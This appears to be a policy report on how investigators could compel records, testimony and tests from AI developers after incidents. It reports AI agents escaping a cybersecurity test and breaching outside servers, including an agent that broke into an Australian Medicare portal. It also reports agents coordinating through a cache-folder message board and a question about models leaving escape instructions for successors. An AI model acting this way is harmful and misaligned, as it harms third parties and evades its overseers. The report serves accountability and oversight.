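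The experiments are more useful for writing demands than for setting a universal standard. A demand should state the question, the depth of access, the number of queries and the computing power, because a company can make generous access useless by limiting the queries. It should also say whether the investigators need to retrain the model or test a version without safeguards, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for some audits. A body could also rehearse its methods on open models before an incident to learn roughly what access each kind of question needs.

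### Existing records and new tests

An order to produce documents normally covers only documents that already exist. If investigators ask how often a model attacks outsiders when its instructions change, and nobody has tested this, the company can truthfully reply that it has no such record. A law that compelled only existing documents would also give developers a reason to avoid tests whose results they might have to hand over.

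It is sometimes unclear whether a request requires a company to find a record or make one. The index would be a new document, though a power to demand written answers, such as the FTC's, should cover it. Exact times for the agents' actions existed somewhere in OpenAI's systems, but someone had to retrieve them. A statute should state that searching, sorting and exporting data count as producing it, so that a company cannot refuse a request because the data is not yet in a file.

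The EU's power to evaluate models goes further than a demand for documents or logs, because it lets officials do the testing. A new American law could give the investigating body the same power and also require tests that only the developer can carry out, such as retraining from a checkpoint. The main clause could read: "On written notice, a developer shall run the tests the notice describes on the models it names, and deliver the complete results and the settings needed to repeat them."

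The body should design the test, because a developer could choose conditions in which its model behaves well. The body's staff should be able to watch the tests, and "complete results" should include failed and abandoned runs. The duty should also cover restoring a withdrawn model. Otherwise, a developer that sensibly shut down a dangerous model would also put it beyond investigation.

The body should usually run a test itself when it can, because a developer asked to run the test learns what the body suspects.

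Companies could fairly object that an open-ended duty would let officials take over their engineers and computers. Congress could limit the computing power that the body may demand without a judge's approval. Reading transcripts and repeating a few short runs would probably fall below the limit, and most retraining would probably exceed it.

### A demand in ten items

Suppose a developer reports on 17 March 2027 that an agent left a cybersecurity test on 10 March and reached another company's server before staff stopped it on 12 March. The investigating body sends a preservation order the same day. On 18 March it sends this demand:

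| Item | Custodian | Format | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Index of models, runs, evaluations and log systems | Head of research infrastructure | Spreadsheet with owners, contents and deletion schedules | 1 January–17 March | To find out what else to request |
| 2. Names and roles of everyone who could approve, pause or restart the test | Chief operating officer | List and organisation charts | 1 January–17 March | To identify decision-makers and witnesses |
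| 3. Test plan, agents' instructions, scoring code and network rules | Head of evaluations | Original files with earlier versions | First draft–17 March | To establish what the agent was told and allowed to do |
| 4. Transcripts of the agents in the test, including reasoning text | Manager of the test platform | Raw data with a time for each action | 1–17 March | To reconstruct what the agents did and why |
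| 5. Network, package-service and password-use logs | Head of security | Raw export with a guide to the fields | 1 January–17 March | To check the transcripts and find other victims |
| 6. Security alerts and staff responses | On-call manager | Complete message threads and tickets | 1 January–17 March | To learn who noticed what, and when |
| 7. Approvals and objections before and during the test | Executive responsible for the test | Emails, minutes and release checklists | 1 February–17 March | To learn why the test went ahead |
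| 8. Earlier escapes and near misses | Head of safety | Incident files and the searches used to find them | 17 March 2026–17 March 2027 | To see whether the incident was part of a pattern |
| 9. Training data, scoring code and checkpoints | Head of training | Inspection and searches at the company's offices | Start of the model's training–10 March | To find out whether training rewarded the behaviour |
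| 10. The model, an earlier checkpoint and a copy of the test environment | Head of research infrastructure | Working copies on an isolated machine, with access to weights and hidden layers | Versions in use on 10 March | To reproduce the behaviour and test explanations |

The custodians are identified by role because the body does not yet know their names. The company would have to name the person in each role and anyone else who holds the records. The index and the list of staff could be due within three days, and most of the other records within two weeks. The body would settle the details of the last two items after reading the index, since it can't plan a retraining experiment before it knows which checkpoints exist.

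Most of the date ranges start well before the escape, because a request that began on 10 March could miss earlier warnings. The period OpenAI chose for the Hugging Face inquiry missed such warnings. The security logs also need to cover more than the known victim. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder.

Item 4 could easily produce more than anyone can read. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which had nothing to do with the attack. The body could ask for a list of all the agents, the full transcripts of those that went outside the permitted environment, and a random sample of the rest. The company would have to preserve the remaining transcripts in case the sample turned up something the company's search had missed.

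Stating the purpose of each item in a demand helps both sides. Engineers who know that the body wants to find out who saw an alert can point to a chat channel the request does not mention. If the company challenges the demand, a judge can narrow one item without striking out the rest.

The body will also need an AI model to help read the material it receives, and should arrange one before an incident. In July, safety filters designed to block hacking at first hindered the investigators' analysis, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI solved this by giving the investigators GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, so a model from another developer would be safer.

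## Taking testimony from executives, engineers and outside witnesses

A message log can show that an engineer opened an alert and let a test continue. Investigators may need testimony to learn whether the engineer understood the alert, or thought that stopping the test was someone else's job.

Witnesses can say who knew about a problem and when, which records often leave out because people share so much news in conversation. They can also explain why they accepted a risk. After the 27 June alert, for example, OpenAI's on-call responders advised that the run could continue, and only they can say what they thought the agents were doing at the time. Engineers can also explain technical records, such as the cache folder that the agents used as a message board.

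Witnesses forget things, and some will protect themselves or their employer, so investigators need to check their answers against the records. Outside experts are also worth questioning. For example, an investigator could ask Wijk and colleagues which of their judgement calls were affected by METR's need for good relations with AI companies.

### The Medicare breach

On 6 October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about another break-in by one of its agents. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance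 scheme.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had run commands on the server, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

The table combines this account with Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

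| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| Early September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
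| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
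| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to send the email after recording the breach, and the government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It reported the latest case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

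### Who came to the hearing

An Australian Senate inquiry led by Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (Express Tribune, 2026) quotes her as saying that they "must front up", but her spokesperson described only "written requests". These were apparently invitations, with no legal penalty for declining. Neither man went. According to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026), both companies blamed the short notice, and Anthropic asked for another date. Press reports sometimes confuse this inquiry with another parliamentary inquiry that also sought answers.

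The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has members from both houses of parliament, held the 6 October hearing in Sydney. According to Stan, this committee had not asked either chief executive to appear. Pearlman (2026) writes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to attend, but Pearlman may have been referring to the Senate's request. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, from the United States. Anthropic's witnesses were Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, Jeffrey Bleich, its international envoy, and David Masters, its head of policy for Australia and New Zealand. Google and Microsoft also sent representatives.

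Kwon seems to have appeared voluntarily. Australian committees can generally summon people who are in Australia, and parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. A summons to someone in San Francisco would be very hard to enforce. The committee could summon a company's local staff, but they would probably not know who had read the security team's record in August.

Australia has commercial leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic. According to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, both companies are waiting for clearance for large data centres in the country and have agreed to be the main buyers of the centres' computing power. A country with such leverage could require a developer to make named employees available for questioning, in person or by video, as a condition of doing business there. This would work better for a large market than for a small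 one that a developer could leave without losing much business.

A company that appears before a committee may still avoid its questions. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* describes a 2024 report in which an Australian Senate committee complained of the "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions".

### What Kwon conceded, and what he left open

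Kwon began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he admitted OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

A committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that people at the company had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he conceded was "not good enough". He also said that Altman had not known about the breach when he met Marles, though others at OpenAI had. Server logs would be very unlikely to show why the company chose that route or what Altman knew.

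Press reports of the hearing do not say who at OpenAI knew by 12 August, who decided to wait, who chose the public inbox, or when Altman found out. Kwon's account of what Altman knew was second-hand. Altman could have answered for himself, and his messages could have confirmed his answer.

Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and accidental, presumably meaning that OpenAI had not intended it. That does not settle whether the agent knew it was breaking in, but the test file it created suggests that it was at least checking what it could do on the server. An engineer with the transcript could have told the committee what the agent wrote in its reasoning at that point.

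Some of the assurances the committee heard were provisional. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further Australian cases but was still reviewing agent runs dating back to November 2025. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Orr said Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee could usefully have asked how Anthropic searched and what the search could have missed.

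Orr's answer was also limited to Australia. Later in October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had been caught trying to access government sites that month. This would contradict Orr only if one of the sites was Australian, but it shows that a narrow question can leave out relevant incidents.

The committee might have learned more from Kwon if it had questioned him later. The government did not publish its nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages until 23 November, seven weeks after he testified and a week before the committee's final report was due. Members also spent some of their time with him on other subjects, and Pearlman reports that one asked for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI.

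### Setting the terms of questioning

Public hearings are useful for obtaining commitments. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with partial information, and the public can hold the company to that. However, members have little time to go through a transcript line by line, and a witness may not be able to describe a vulnerability safely in public. An investigating body should usually question people in private first and hold a public hearing once it knows what to ask.

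Written questions are easier for a company to manage than interviews because lawyers can draft the replies and nobody can follow up on the spot. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but needed the help of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to arrange it. They sent OpenAI written questions instead, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

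According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), House members asked for the internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chairman, then sent 16 questions, including why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of rogue behaviour. That question is much like the one the Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to pursue. From January, Democratic committee chairmen in the House could subpoena the answers.

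A deliberate lie under oath about something important can be perjury. In the United States, knowingly lying to federal investigators can be a crime even without an oath. An investigating body should still use an oath for formal interviews, with a full recording, because the oath removes any doubt about whether the witness was speaking casually. The body can skip the oath when an engineer is just explaining how a database works.

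An engineer may not want to criticise a manager in front of a lawyer who represents the company. That lawyer would also learn what each witness had said and could prepare the next. But it would be unfair to question people alone when their answers could get them fired or prosecuted. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets a witness bring one representative of their choice, who may not answer for them. An AI body could adopt this rule and also bar the developer's lawyers from sitting in on employees' interviews. The developer could still pay for a lawyer chosen by the employee.

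Executives can explain decisions and commit the company to changes, but engineers are more likely to know what happened. In the Medicare case, a sensible order would have been:

1. the security staff who recorded the breach by 12 August
2. whoever wrote and approved the email of 10 September
3. the managers they reported to
4. Kwon, and then Altman.

By the time investigators interviewed Altman, they would know who had tried to tell him and could show him the messages, but the executives would hear about the earlier interviews. Holding the interviews within a few days of each other and instructing witnesses not to discuss them with colleagues would help.

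The FTC may soon question people in this more formal way. An unnamed source told Engadget that the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, in addition to the documents it has already demanded. Later in October, Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the FTC had sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives and people at other, unnamed AI companies. That report is thin and warrants caution.

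CBS News wrote that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, but the agency takes testimony itself, normally in private. No testimony had become public by early December, but executives could have testified without the public knowing. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside organisations, which could include METR, though neither CBS News nor Engadget names it.

### Protecting people who answer

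In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer a question if a truthful answer could help convict them of a crime. Companies have no such right, so a developer would have to hand over a log that incriminated it. But an engineer who had deleted part of the log could refuse to explain why.

Federal law lets certain agencies, with the attorney general's approval, grant immunity to a witness who invokes the privilege against self-incrimination and order the witness to answer. Prosecutors then may not use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against the witness. The FTC and the NTSB are among these agencies, but Congress would have to make sure that the law covered a new AI board.

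Giving a witness immunity can undermine a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses, and prosecutors dropped the case. An AI board should therefore offer immunity mainly to junior staff who have information it cannot get elsewhere, and consult prosecutors before offering it to anyone who made the important decisions.

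Immunity would not stop someone from suing the company. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for alleged breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget. An OpenAI employee might therefore worry that testifying would harm the company's defence. Australian law goes further by largely preventing courts from using parliamentary witnesses' evidence against them. This protection mattered in October because the government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law.

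The joint committee has proposed a narrower protection for companies, described in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. Regulators could not impose penalties using information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. Companies would have less reason to delay reports, as OpenAI did. But like CISA's 2023 draft for a cyber board, the proposal could shield a company that holds nearly all the evidence, and it would not protect an engineer from retaliation by their employer.

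Employees have reason to fear retaliation if they testify. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over fired safety researchers and asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. A law on testimony should go further than SB 53 and protect every employee and contractor who gives evidence, whatever their job. A company that dismisses a witness within a year or two of their testimony should have to prove that it had another reason.

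A confidentiality agreement generally cannot excuse someone from answering a valid subpoena. It can still discourage employees from coming forward before they receive one, and some agreements require them to warn the company first. Since 2016, American trade secrets law has protected people who tell officials a secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection may not cover someone who reports a dangerous but legal practice. Congress could solve this by voiding any contract term that penalises someone for speaking to the investigating body or requires them to tell the company about it.

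### The burden on outside witnesses

Evaluators, former employees, customers, campaigners and other people outside the developer may also have useful evidence. Most of them have done nothing wrong and can't afford a large legal team. A demand that takes an OpenAI lawyer a few hours to answer could occupy a small charity for weeks.

OpenAI's use of subpoenas shows how burdensome they can be. In 2025 it subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. A sheriff delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had helped draft SB 53 and opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked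 who funded Encode and whether the group had been in contact with Musk.

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said his group got a nearly identical subpoena covering all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Johnston suspected that the company might want to overwhelm his group with paperwork while two state attorneys general decided whether to approve its restructuring.

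Kwon, the executive who later testified in Sydney, denied this. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early on, that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to align it with other rules.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding the groups. Calvin says Musk was not, and Johnston said he would happily have answered if OpenAI had simply asked. Why the company needed their correspondence about a state safety law is much less clear. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said that he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking.

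The request for communications with former employees is the most worrying part for future inquiries. If a developer can use a lawsuit to learn which former employees have spoken to its critics, it could also try to learn who has spoken to investigators. Congress should bar litigants from obtaining a witness's confidential communications with investigators unless a judge finds that a fair trial requires them.

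The body should also follow stricter rules than OpenAI did. It should first ask an outside witness a short, specific question, and demand documents only if the answer is inadequate. It should pay small organisations' reasonable costs and not ask about their contacts with journalists and lawmakers unless directly relevant. For METR, this might mean demanding the unredacted Hugging Face report and a day of interviews, but not every message its staff had exchanged with AI companies.

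## Legal objections, and what happens when a developer refuses

In 2026 OpenAI promised to cooperate with the FTC and California's attorney general. A developer can instead challenge a demand in court. American judges settled most of the possible arguments decades ago, usually in the government's favour, but even a losing challenge can delay compliance by a year or more.

### Breadth and purpose

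The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). In 1947 the FTC ordered a group of salt producers to report in detail on how they were complying with an earlier order about pricing. Two of them refused and accused the agency of a "fishing expedition", since it had no evidence that they had broken the order. The Court assumed that this description was accurate and still ruled for the FTC. It held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that a company is obeying the law, as long as the agency has authority for the inquiry, its demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

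Breadth alone rarely defeats a demand. Lawyers cite the Eighth Circuit's *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961) for the rule that a court should enforce even a broad subpoena if the material is relevant. Judges are more willing to soften a demand's terms than to reject it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957), an airline regulator got the documents it wanted, under arrangements that minimized disruption to the business. A developer that received a detailed demand after an agent's escape might win extra time to export transcripts, but it would probably still have to answer every item that had a stated purpose and date range. A demand for "everything about safety" would be much easier to attack.

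The company also has to raise its objection with the agency first. The two salt producers had never asked the FTC to narrow its order, so the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the order was excessive.

A developer could argue instead that the law does not cover the model. OpenAI might say, for example, that consumer law does not apply to a research model that no consumer has used. This argument is weak at the subpoena stage. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), a manufacturer resisted a Labor Department subpoena by arguing that the relevant law did not apply to some of its plants. The court held that the department should decide that question first, with the evidence in front of it. The FTC may therefore find it easier to obtain records about unreleased models than its consumer protection remit suggests, although it would still have to prove that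 the law applied before it could win a case. Officials also don't need much proof to get a subpoena enforced, since their sworn statements can be enough to show that a demand is proper, according to Mass Legal Services' *U.S. v. Comley*.

Courts take bad motives more seriously. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, after finding that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting on X. A developer that had criticised the president could make a similar argument. A board vote and a written purpose would help an investigating body rebut it.

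### A chance to object before the penalty

Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the records, so a law that required developers to store transcripts for a fixed period should not face the same objection.

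An ordinary subpoena meets the requirement, because the recipient can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel it. The judges also said that police who reasonably suspect an owner will alter the records before the hearing can guard them until then, or get a warrant without warning the owner. Someone investigating an AI developer could similarly have a neutral third party hold a copy of the transcripts while the court decides.

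The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court had recognised only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It then declined to add hotels, partly because running one is not inherently dangerous. A government could cite the summer's break-ins as evidence that frontier AI is dangerous. However, the court has also looked for a history of government oversight, which frontier AI lacks, so Congress should not count on the court adding it to the list.

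A company that objects in good faith could still face some penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, subpoena documents and testimony. The secretary could impose a daily fine only after a hearing, but the bill does not specify whether the fine would cover the days spent waiting for that hearing. The salt companies similarly feared that the government would let ruinous penalties build up while it delayed going to court. The Supreme Court said judges might be able to step in if an agency did this, but did not decide the question. Congress could address the problem by pausing the fine during a prompt challenge and charging for the whole period if the judge finds the objection frivolous.

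### Privileged reviews and incriminating records

Legal privilege is likely to cause investigators more trouble. In the 1970s lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, questioned managers around the world about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that it can get legal advice, but does not cover the facts themselves. Investigators could not ask an OpenAI engineer what she told the company's lawyers about the alert of 27 June, but they could ask what she did when she saw it.

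After a serious incident, a developer may have its law firm hire the technical experts and then claim that their report is protected from disclosure. Courts do not always accept this claim. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report anyway for business reasons. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make the email privileged either. But someone has to check these claims document by document, so a developer that routinely sent safety reviews through its lawyers could slow an inquiry considerably.

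Congress could require a technical report on the cause of every serious incident. The developer would be writing the report to meet a legal duty, so it would be much harder to present as legal advice. Companies also worry that if they show a privileged document to officials, private litigants will get it too, and most American courts would treat the privilege as lost. Federal law removes this risk for banks that give privileged documents to their supervisors, and an AI law could do the same for developers.

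Legal privilege is narrower in the EU than in the United States. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that, in competition investigations, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission could read some emails that American investigators could not.

Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt*, and in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* the Court denied it to officers for company records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court required a man who ran two small companies to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had produced them. The head of security at an AI company would therefore have to hand over its incident logs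 even if they incriminated her.

The EU gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply documents and facts that prove its guilt, but may not force it to admit a violation that the Commission has to prove. *Orkem* was a competition case, but if the same rule applied to AI, the Commission could ask OpenAI when its staff first saw the agents' message board and who knew about it. OpenAI could challenge a question such as "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?" The Commission can easily respect this limit, and questions about facts produce more useful answers.

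### Trade secrets

A developer's training methods can be worth billions of dollars if competitors don't know them. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides. The court held that the agency might have to pay if it disclosed data that a statute had guaranteed would stay confidential when Monsanto submitted it. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after a new statute specified which data the agency could disclose.

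A developer would struggle to use this ruling to keep records from an investigating body. A trade secret keeps most of its value if the officials who read it keep it confidential. Even if a court found that the federal government had taken property, the usual remedy is compensation, which does not let a company refuse the demand. A law that allows publication is more open to challenge. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state lists of their ingredients, which it could then publish.

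xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, on trade secret grounds. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's March 2026 finding that the claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a more specific complaint might do better. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would have to explain why its position was different. It adds that AB 2013 covers systems built before the law existed. The companies that built them could argue that, unlike Monsanto with its later data, they never had a chance to decide whether to accept the terms.

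### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Objections on this ground mainly threaten laws that require publication. A subpoena for existing logs would seldom raise a serious free speech problem, because the company gives the logs to an official rather than to the public.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on which test a judge applies. A law that dictates what a company must say normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. If the required statement counts as commercial speech (roughly, speech connected to a sale), the government needs only a substantial interest and a law that goes no further than necessary. The easiest test for the government to meet covers purely factual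 and uncontroversial disclosures, but judges disagree about when it applies.

In the xAI case, Judge Jesus Bernal applied the middle test to AB 2013 and refused to block it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI models, which ties them to a possible purchase. He also rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence what its models say. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he warned xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting greater transparency. Atkins reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*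 (2026) that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November.

Nine days earlier the same court had ruled on two California climate laws, and its reasoning could easily apply to AI. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to publish their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish predictions about how climate change would affect their business. One judge would have blocked all the emissions reporting.

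By this reasoning, a state could probably make a developer publish how many security incidents it has had, how long its models work without supervision, or when it first learned of a breach. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable, because it requires a prediction. SB 53's publication rules require both kinds of statement, so a challenge might succeed against part of the law.

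Keeping a report confidential does not fully remove the First Amendment problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges objected to making businesses give opinions about harmful content. Businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the assessments would not be made public, but the judges did not accept that this exempted them from the First Amendment. An investigating body would be legally safer if it demanded records, test results and factual answers and then wrote the assessment itself. Its published conclusions would be the government's own speech, so the developer could not complain of compelled speech.

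### Records and people abroad

American courts can usually order a company to produce records it controls, even if they are stored abroad. Microsoft challenged this in 2013 by refusing to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with a law that requires communications and cloud companies to produce data they control, whichever country it is stored in. An AI statute should apply the same rule to model weights and transcripts. Otherwise a developer could delay disclosure for several years by storing them in a foreign data centre.

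Questioning a person who is abroad is harder than obtaining files stored there. An American court can summon a US citizen from abroad in some circumstances, but not a foreign engineer who lives and works in London. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law", so investigators would probably have to ask a foreign government for help or make the developer bring the engineer to an interview.

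Most of the companies the EU wants to question are American. Its AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission can therefore send its questions to an address in Europe, and a company with offices and customers there will find a fine hard to ignore. A company without them may refuse. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, plus £100 for each further day. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay.

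China would be the hardest case. Its law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. An American court could still order a Chinese developer to produce its logs, but the developer might choose to break American law rather than Chinese law. Access to the US market worked as leverage when China kept American inspectors away from its auditors. It would be weaker leverage against a developer that releases its model weights for free.

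### From the first refusal to contempt

Most disputes begin with a negotiation. A company that receives an FTC demand must first discuss its objections with the agency's staff, and has at most 20 days to petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. Because these petitions are public, a developer that wants to hide an investigation from customers or investors has a reason to resolve its objections with the staff.

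If the talks fail, the FTC has to go to court. A U.S. Department of Justice brief quotes the law that allows a federal court to order a company to produce evidence or testify, and to punish disobedience as contempt. The company can appeal, but normally has to obey the order in the meantime unless a court pauses it. The European Commission can fine a company without going to court first, and the company can then challenge the fine in court.

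The time this takes varies widely. The dates for xAI come partly from PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

| Dispute | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt producers: reports to the FTC | Order of 2 September 1947 | Supreme Court rules for the FTC on 6 February 1950 | 29 months |
| X in Australia: answers about child abuse material | Notice of 22 February 2023 | Appeal court upholds the notice on 31 July 2025 | 29 months |
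| Elon Musk: testimony about his purchase of Twitter shares | Missed interview on 15 September 2023 | He testifies on 3 October 2024 | Over 12 months |
| xAI: public summary of training data | Lawsuit of 29 December 2025 | Appeal hearing on 18 November 2026 | Almost 11 months to the hearing |
| Twitter: account data for a criminal investigation | Warrant of 17 January 2023 | Twitter complies on 9 February 2023 | 23 days |

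Musk's case followed the American sequence. The SEC, which was investigating his share purchases, asked a court in October 2023 to make him testify, three weeks after he had failed to appear. The court ordered him to do so in February 2024. He missed another appointment that September because of a rocket launch, and finally testified in October, more than a year after he first failed to appear. The SEC asked for sanctions, but the judge refused because Musk had now testified and had offered to pay the $2,923 that the agency had spent on travel, so the delay cost him almost nothing.

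X's main argument in Australia was that the duty to answer the regulator's questions ended when Twitter, which had received them, merged into X. Judges rejected this argument twice. An AI law should make a demand for information binding on any company that takes over the developer.

The Twitter warrant shows how quickly a court can force disclosure. Twitter held back the data while it contested a ban on telling the account holder, Donald Trump, about the warrant. On 7 February 2023 the judge gave the company until the end of the afternoon to comply, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay, doubling each day after. Twitter complied two days later and owed $350,000. This was a search warrant in a criminal case, so the judge had more reason to hurry than in most regulatory disputes. xAI's lawsuit did not delay California, because AB 2013 stayed in force while the judges considered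 the case. Delay is worst when a company can withhold the evidence until the last appeal is over.

### What a refusal would cost

A statutory fine has to be larger than the benefit of delay, and most proposals look weak on this point. The salt companies risked a fine of $100 a day, which would have come to less than $90,000 over the whole 29 months.

For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $2 million a day would take 300 days to reach that amount. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's higher rate of $20 million a day applies to defying an emergency order. Such an order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and usage data, so destroying them could trigger the higher rate.

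| Penalty | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, for refusing an auditor: up to $1 million a day | $30 million | $90 million | $365 million |
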